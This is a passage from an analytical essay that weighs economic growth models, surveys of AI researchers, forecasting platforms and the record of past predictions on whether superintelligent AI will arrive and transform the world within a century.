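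He also had an economic reason to expect machine intelligence to cause the jump. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that no change in a single industry could do it, because farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy. Wages take about two-thirds of all income, so a cheap replacement for human labour would affect almost everything. The machines would only need to match people. Factories could make them much faster than parents and schools can raise workers, and their cost would fall along with the cost of computing. On this argument, explosive growth does not require an intelligence explosion. (The article puts the new doubling time at between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by its speed-ups of 60- and 250-fold actually gives between three weeks and three months.)

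### Growth that feeds on itself

Other researchers see a continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. A larger economy has more people to think of new ideas, and one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Suppose, then, that the growth rate rises with output Y:

growth rate = s × Y^b

Here s is a constant, and b sets the strength of the feedback. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, output reaches infinity after

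1 / (b × current growth rate) years.

With b = 0.5 and initial growth of 3% a year, output would become infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next doubling takes only 71% as long. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8, and infinitely many fit into 67 years. The model of AI research with r above 1 behaves in the same way. Growth would reach 30% a year after 60 years, when output would be 100 times its starting level.

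AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts b between 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.75, the 67 years shrink to 44.

The most careful attempt to fit such a curve is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy. It uses estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when four million people lived on $400 a year each ($1.6 billion in total), to 2019, when output was about $74 trillion. Roodman added random shocks to the equation because plagues, wars and inventions affect later growth as well as output at the time. He then simulated 10,000 possible histories from each end of the series.

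Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in his fitted model it is almost certain. The median date is 2047, with a margin of error of 16 years, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson found that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. These probabilities allow for chance events and for errors in fitting the curve, but they assume that the equation itself is right.

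By the formula above, recent growth is too slow for output to diverge in 2047. Roodman's estimate of b is about 0.55, and world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. With those figures, the formula gives a divergence date of around 2068. To diverge in 2047, output would have to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. So the fitted curve matches the level of output in 2019 fairly well but is far too steep there. When Roodman fitted the model to earlier data and used it to predict the next figure, growth since 1990 was also consistently slower than predicted. Growth between 1820 and 1913 was faster than predicted, so the model doesn't fully capture the industrial revolution either.

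He nevertheless argues that the acceleration has a basis in ordinary economics. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice as many workers, schools and machines produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. If investment rises in proportion, each input then grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Growth gets faster because technology improves along with everything else. The standard models of the 1950s avoided this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy.

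Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. New inventions take time to spread, which alone rules it out. When he added natural resources to the model, the simulated economy shot upwards, used them up and collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that it could spike or plunge. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another growth explosion.

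### Poor data and a broken trend

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reviewed six datasets of past population and found that all of them rely on broadly the same method, "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures both Hanson and Roodman used, acknowledged this, writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

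In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced one influential set of estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological data that economists had apparently not used before. He found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating for thousands of years. The data fit a one-off change around the industrial revolution at least as well, and in that case there may be no long-run pattern to extrapolate.

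In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population figures for the year 1 are too uncertain to show acceleration over the following 1,500 years, since an error of a factor of 1.5 would change the answer. But growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best data, and Christiano thought a series of three steady modes fits that period terribly. He also pointed out that such a series has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better.

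Garfinkel's essay mostly tested whether growth rises in direct proportion to output (b = 1). Roodman replied in a comment that any b above zero eventually produces a divergence, so rejecting b = 1 doesn't settle the question. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, all of which may be over.

A smooth curve and a series of jumps both lead to very fast growth if they continue, so the choice between them matters less than the choice between either of them and Garfinkel's one-off change. The evidence doesn't rule out a one-off change, and I would not expect better data on ancient farmers to do so.

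The recent slowdown is harder to dismiss, because it happened in the period with good data. According to Slate Star Codex's *1960*, the economy's doubling time fell for most of history, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, until the trend broke around 1960. In the 1960 population model, population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but the actual growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

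Falling birth rates may also explain why output stopped accelerating. For most of history, more food meant more surviving children, and more people produced more ideas, which led to more food. After about 1900, people in richer countries had fewer children, so rising output no longer increased the number of people who could have ideas. Ideas also get harder to find, so a steady rise in the number of researchers produces only steady growth.

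AI could restore the link, because an economy that can turn output into AI workers no longer depends on how many children people have. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that this theory explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth in output per person in the richest countries over the last 150, which is an advantage over a curve alone. But economists already knew about the slowdown when they developed these models, and Korotayev, who expects change to slow after the singular point, can also explain the slowdown. The two views differ on what happens once machines can replace workers, and history has no example of that.

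### What happens when machines can replace workers

Davidson's report asked how likely it is that annual growth will exceed 30% before 2100. He argues that it might, partly from the history of growth and partly because models of modern growth usually become explosive once capital can replace labour. More machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. Davidson also argues that even someone who trusts none of these models can't be sure growth won't change again, because it has changed greatly in the past.

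*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch, reports that he put the probability of explosive growth this century at about 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments themselves and thought widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 was about as likely as not. They warned against high confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying the models far beyond anything economists have tested.

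Erdil and Besiroglu's first calculation concerns returns to scale. If AI systems can do all human work, investment can increase the supply of every kind of worker and machine. Suppose that doubling them all multiplies output by 2^β. If this simply duplicated the economy, β would be 1, but shortages of land or minerals could make it smaller. Using estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find in the American economy, they also calculate that doubling research inputs eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32. Growth therefore accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, that is, if β is above 0.68.

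Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these results rest on a "knife edge", because growth eventually settles down if returns to capital are even slightly below constant. This is a fair criticism of models without research. With research, any β from 0.68 upwards produces an explosion, which is a fairly wide range. But the outcome still depends on returns to capital. If fixed resources reduce β to 0.6, the total is only 0.92, and the explosion doesn't happen.

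In their second calculation, they leave out new technology and test whether AI workers would be cheap enough to drive rapid growth. Hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, cost about $15,000 in 2023. If software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, the economy could grow by 30% a year by saving about 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for Western countries. If the brain needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, the hardware costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast. At the rate Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for falling hardware prices, though, the cost would fall tenfold in about eight years. They left out the cost of robots and the rise in chip prices that huge demand would cause.

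Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would lose wealth and military power to others. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to stop industry from spreading. However, hiding a data centre is much harder than smuggling a blueprint, and they accept that governments could police large training runs for some time.

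Epoch's GATE model (2025) describes the path to full automation in more detail. It links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. Users can change its assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on GATE, so it is not an independent check on their review.

### The work that machines can't yet do

These results all change if some essential work still needs people. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Farming is the clearest example. A growing share of spending then goes to services whose productivity is hard to raise. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that televisions and food are poor substitutes for health care and education.

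Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built a model of automation on this observation. In their model, output depends on a range of tasks, and people do each task until a machine takes over. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve" therefore limit growth.

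The tenfold limit on speeding up research applies to any single job. If software does nine hours of a ten-hour task instantly, the last hour remains, so the whole task gets only ten times faster.

A whole economy can do somewhat better, because people who used to do the automated tasks can move to the others. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people and machines do the rest in unlimited quantities, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). The number ρ is negative and describes how far cheap tasks can make up for scarce ones. The further it is below zero, the less they can. With 10% of tasks left, the formula gives these results:

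| ρ | Rise in output | Average growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution at all (ρ → −∞) | 10-fold | 26% a year | 8% a year |
| −2 | 32-fold | 41% a year | 12% a year |
| −1 | 100-fold | 58% a year | 17% a year |

Automating 90% of all work could produce explosive growth for a decade, but not if the automation takes thirty years. After that decade, growth would slow again unless machines took over the remaining tasks.

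Erdil and Besiroglu consider values below −2 implausible, because estimates from studies of the American economy range from −1.2 to −0.14. But those studies measured how easily capital replaces labour, not how easily one task can substitute for another. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of machine work, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

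Aghion and colleagues showed that growth can stay steady even when automation is nearly complete. If ρ is −1 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output per person grows by about 2% a year in the long run. After 150 years machines do 78% of the tasks, but growth is still 2%, so someone watching only the growth rate would not notice how much had changed. Growth speeds up only if machines take over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate.

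In their example, workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. If machines were about to replace labour entirely, the owners of machines should be receiving a rising share. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for such signs in official statistics and concluded in 2015 that an economic singularity was not near. Tests like his can detect a change only after it has begun to affect the whole economy, so they may give little warning.

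### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Charles Jones, a co-author of that model, has since tried to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that in the American economy since 1950, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They also found that if no more tasks had moved to machines after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

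Jones and Tonetti then projected the same process forward. If AI continues the pattern of the economy as a whole, growth rises slowly, to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes become infinite around 2060. They call even this explosion "notably slow", because it comes only when machines take over the last tasks.

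These results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they describe this measurement as heroic. An earlier draft seems to have been more pessimistic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites its predictions that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

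2060 falls well within the century the claim allows. The paper's two scenarios use the same model but lead to different conclusions about whether AI will transform the economy by 2109. They differ in how fast machines improve at new tasks, and we can't infer that rate from economic history if AI turns out to be a different kind of machine from earlier ones.

### Where the economists and the optimists part

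Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. That seems right, but several other assumptions matter too.

Growth forecasts differ partly in the period they cover. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1% higher on the first estimate and 7% higher on the second. Jones and Tonetti report both figures. Both are far below explosive growth, but they are not forecasts of what more capable machines might do in 2060, so someone could accept both Acemoglu's number and Davidson's 30% without contradiction.

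Growth forecasts probably depend most on how general AI becomes. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, whereas the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti reaches 13%. The blogger thinks AI will be general enough to take over the remaining tasks much sooner than their model assumes, and objects to its fixed list of tasks, because a scarce task stops being a bottleneck if people can find ways to do without it. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing old tasks, such as ploughing with a tractor instead of an ox. They add that when tasks complement one another, new tasks can reduce output by creating more weak links.

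A superintelligent machine would, by definition, leave few intellectual bottlenecks to growth, though physical work, laws and a preference for human company could remain as bottlenecks. Most past automation involved machines that did one thing well, so its slow effects are weaker evidence about superintelligence than about today's AI. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth include the chance that widespread automation doesn't happen by 2100, so someone who assumes that superintelligence arrives by, say, 2050 should put the probability higher than they do.

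In the bottleneck argument of Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks, so the large gains come late. Harm can come earlier, because a chain fails when a single link breaks. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software would do little for growth, but it could help someone attack the financial system.

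## Expert forecasts and the record of past predictions

Models of explosive growth describe what follows once machines can do most human work, but they don't predict when that will happen. Researchers usually estimate the date by asking people who work on AI. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, did this in 1972 with the audience of a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought anything like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. Today people mostly remember the researchers who expected it much sooner.

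### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that was sent to 549 people, including conference participants and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 170 people who replied, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

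Müller and Bostrom also asked experts how long it would take to go from human-level AI to machines that far surpass humans. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Combined with the median forecast of a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075, this implies about a two-thirds chance of superintelligence by 2105. The calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

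AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys that ask about a more demanding milestone, "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that outperformed every scientist would not qualify if it did plumbing worse than a human plumber or cost more, so the forecast dates may be too late for a claim about intellectual work. Some respondents instead answered a question about the "full automation of labour", the point when machines could take over every occupation.

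| Answers given | Replies analysed | Response rate | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | 31% | 2040, with the easier definition | not asked |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

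The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, in which respondents collectively gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Some people who had answered in 2016 were surveyed again, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for this change to be statistically significant, but it gives no sign that individual researchers were coming to expect the technology sooner. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

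AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and dropped those from people it had invited by mistake. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

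Researchers also expect such machines to have large effects. In the 2024 answers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. This is evidence about whether AI will transform the world as well as about risk, since someone who expected AI to change little would not put the chance that high.

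### Wording can move the date by decades

Taken literally, the survey definitions mean that high-level machine intelligence cannot arrive before the full automation of labour. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Yet the 2024 respondents put full automation 56 years later, and the gap in 2022 was 105 years. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that different participants answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the two dates.

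Nobody has fully explained the gap, and the researchers who ran the latest survey say the reason is unclear. Respondents asked about labour had first considered particular occupations, including ones they expected machines to take over last, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. But definitions and question order may not explain the whole gap. The gap matters for the century claim because the forecast date for full automation was later than 2109 in three of the four surveys. Quoting only those forecasts could make it seem that AI researchers doubt the claim, although full automation includes physical work that the claim doesn't require.

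Whether a survey asks for a year or a probability has a smaller effect on forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event will have a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. The first question tends to produce earlier dates.

Each respondent supplies only three pairs of year and probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. If a researcher gives 5%, 15% and 35% for three dates within the next fifty years, the analyst has to extrapolate the year when that person's probability would reach 50%. The published year comes from the averaged curve, so it need not match a typical respondent's answer. This method is probably precise enough to place high-level machine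 intelligence in the first or second half of the century, but not to distinguish 2042 from 2047.

All these surveys ask respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. That assumption rules out several of what Chalmers calls "defeaters", such as nuclear war, so the unconditional chances must be somewhat lower than the survey estimates.

### Who answers, and what they know

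Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. People who think a question is important are more likely to spend time on it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that selection may favour optimists about the field. There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list, so the sample probably contains too few people who have seen the newest systems.

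Müller and Bostrom's sample had a more obvious slant. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of their 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, while only 29 were among the most-cited authors. One would expect people who choose to work on general intelligence to think it is near, and they did give earlier dates. But the most-cited authors gave even odds of its arrival by 2050, so the slant accounts for a difference of about a decade.

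Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will advance. In the 2016 survey, researchers in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those in North America expected it in 74, although both groups read and published in the same conference proceedings. Some of the researchers' shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. They gave even odds that AI could write a high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022.

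Very few surveys have asked about superintelligence directly. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, about two-thirds chose "more than 25 years", and a quarter said never. Etzioni presented this as evidence against worrying about superintelligence. It is weak evidence against the claim that superintelligence will transform the world within a century, because "more than 25 years" includes every date from 2041 onwards.

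### Forecasters and platforms in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel to avoid some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and, for comparison, the general public. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields.

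The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that agreement comes before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

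If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80% and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, so the year by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not must be later. The panel still gives the century claim some of its best support, because it includes forecasting specialists with no particular stake in AI. The support is incomplete, since the best professionals would still outperform an AI that only just met the definition of AGI.

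The question asks what other panellists will say, which makes the answers harder to interpret. In one such case, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. That could mean a 23% chance that all panellists will say so, or near certainty that 23% of them will. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answer as a plain probability, but changed its wording after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected. The 2100 question is less ambiguous because it asks about a majority, but a majority could still be slow to agree that a machine had reached a milestone.

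The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. In late July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters together expected the first general AI system in October 2032, and about 1,800 expected a "weakly general" one in August 2028. Both questions define the system by a list of tests. The harder list includes holding a long conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and assembling a complicated model car. These tests are easier to check than a panel's opinion, but a system could pass them all without being the best at anything, so the forecasts are for something less capable than superintelligence.

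A recent poll shows how little people agree on the terms. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% said AGI, meaning AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, already existed. About 6% said superintelligence already existed. The sample is small, but the researchers were describing the present, so different views of the future can't explain their disagreement.

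### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, although Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Alexander's median was later still, and he suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

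The group's dates have since moved in both directions:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had.
- In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their dates slightly earlier again.
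- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. By this they mean roughly that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work with the best humans and no AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

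The main reason for the November change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

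Earlier forecasts gave such a speed-up a low probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, in the next few years, six years of progress would happen in two, a threefold pace. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. METR's central estimate is a twofold pace at one company, so it doesn't yet prove these forecasts wrong.

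Outsiders can't check METR's estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version because competitors might have used it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the forecasts, using figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than they assume, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

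The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions are in the right direction but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance. That seems reasonable. One careful forecaster moved a date by three years because of a single report whose key data are secret, which suggests that the earlier date also had little evidence behind it. Anthropic forecasts "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is close to Amodei's "country of geniuses". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this forecast precisely enough to test and argues that it will probably prove wrong.

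### Dated predictions and what happened

The deadlines of many forecasts about machine intelligence have already passed. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known early forecast. Sceptics made predictions too, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, about chess, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and the astrophysicist Piet Hut, about the board game Go, to the *New York Times*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants predicted whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

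| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years machines will be able to do any work a man can do | False in 1985 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more probable than not in the twentieth century | No such machine by 2000 |
| Vinge, 1993 (abstract) | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | No superhuman intelligence by 2023 |
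| Vinge, 1993 (main text) | Would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Right about 2005; otherwise open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, the Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Open; its authors graded 2025 as slower than predicted |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | A program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence | False in 1997 |
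| Hut, 1997 | Beating humans at Go may take a hundred years or longer | Took 19 years |
| Tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2% from superforecasters, 9% from AI experts | Happened in July 2025 |

Good and the tournament forecasters gave probabilities, so a single outcome can't prove them wrong. An event with a 2% chance should still happen one time in fifty. In his abstract, Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence, so someone could claim he was right because the necessary computers existed in 2023 and only the software was missing. That reading would make his prediction almost impossible to prove wrong.

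Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045 are still open, but he made many shorter-range ones in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he reviewed 147 of these and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions independently. They rated about half of the predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true. For 2019 they gave those ratings to only about a quarter, and judged more than half outright false. Vague wording explains some of the difference between Kurzweil's score and theirs. The decline from 2009 to 2019 suggests that his predictions get less accurate the further ahead he looks. That is a reason to doubt his dates of 2029 and 2045, though it doesn't show how far off they are.

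Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of *AI 2027* in February 2026. They found that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen after 46 months, in early 2029. Nine months after the grading, the same group concluded that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted. Progress can be behind the scenario on some measures and ahead on others, so neither assessment establishes when the scenario's later events would happen.

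Kokotajlo's reputation comes largely from a forecast he wrote in 2021 of the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten judged mostly right up to early 2025. Two of its main errors were predicting events too late. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and an AI played the negotiation game Diplomacy well about three years before he expected. The other was predicting a wave of AI-written propaganda that did not appear. This is an impressive record for one person, but his readers picked him out after the fact from many people who were making predictions.

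Hofstadter's and Hut's sceptical forecasts failed because both assumed that a machine would need human-like understanding to win at a difficult game, and engineers found a way to win without it. The same mistake can make an optimist overconfident. Someone who believes that only general intelligence could write a good essay or win a medal will conclude that a machine that does either has general intelligence.

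### Does everyone predict it within their own lifetime?

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in the 1990s that colleagues who expected to upload their minds tended to predict that the technology would arrive around the time they turned seventy. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. On this view, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest date that would still let them benefit from it.

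The famous forecasters seem to fit the pattern. Good would have been 84 at the end of the twentieth century, Vinge would have been 86 in late 2030, and Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045. But these are only a few cases, and people remember them partly because they are famous.

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used the Singularity Institute's collection of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Where they could find a forecaster's age, they compared the predicted date with the year the forecaster could expect to die. If the law were true, the predicted dates would cluster shortly before that year, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster. Some forecasters predicted that AI would arrive decades before their expected death, and others long after it.

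The predictions better fit another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing. Experts and non-experts gave very similar answers, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. We would expect these similarities if experts had no special insight into when AI would arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala thought this unsurprising, given what psychologists know about expertise. Judgement improves when experts get quick feedback, see similar cases many times and can break a problem into parts. A weather forecaster finds out within a day whether a forecast was right, but someone who predicts human-level AI might wait fifty years for one result and have no chance to try again.

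The latest AI Impacts date of 2042 was 18 years away when researchers gave it, so it falls inside the suspicious range. But the expected wait had been 45 years in 2016, so it fell by 27 years in only eight. A habit of saying "twenty years" would not have produced the earlier answer of 45. The shorter wait shows only that researchers changed their minds, which could be due to enthusiasm as easily as to evidence.

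### What failed predictions imply about a century

Until human-level AI exists, every prediction that it would exist by a date now past is false, whether it eventually arrives next year or never. The record of failed predictions therefore adds no evidence beyond the fact that nobody has built it yet. Predictions with early deadlines are also the first to be counted as failures, so a 1965 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 is not yet among them.

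A prediction can come true much later than forecast. In the late 1950s, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. If Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years also took four times as long, it would come true in 2045. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that the prediction will eventually come true, as the one about chess did.

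The record gives good reason to distrust narrow ranges and confident forecasters. The spread around a survey date such as 2042 should be much wider than the respondents allowed, in both directions. A wider spread raises both the chance that smarter-than-human machines arrive within a few years and the chance that the century ends without them. Sceptics were wrong about Go and the Olympiad, so long forecasts deserve the same caution as short ones.

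The long failure to build smarter-than-human machines can also be used as evidence. AI research has existed as a field for 70 years, since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, puts the chance of success in the next m years at m/(n + m + 1) after n years without success. This gives a 12% chance in the next ten years and a 51% chance in the 74 years to the end of 2100. By this rule, success is unlikely in any particular decade but about as likely as not by the end of the century.

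Tom Davidson objects that Laplace's rule gives estimates that are too high, because it assigns a 50% chance of success to the first year of research, when nobody knew how to begin. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), he replaced that starting point with more cautious ones, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed, and estimated a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His 20% differs from Laplace's 51% mainly because the two methods assume different chances of success before the field began, and the failures since 1956 are too few to show which assumption is right.

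## Measured progress of AI systems

Tests of working AI systems give more direct evidence of how close anyone has come to building a human-level machine than the failures since 1956, which show only that nobody has built one. The most influential measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

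### How METR measures a time horizon

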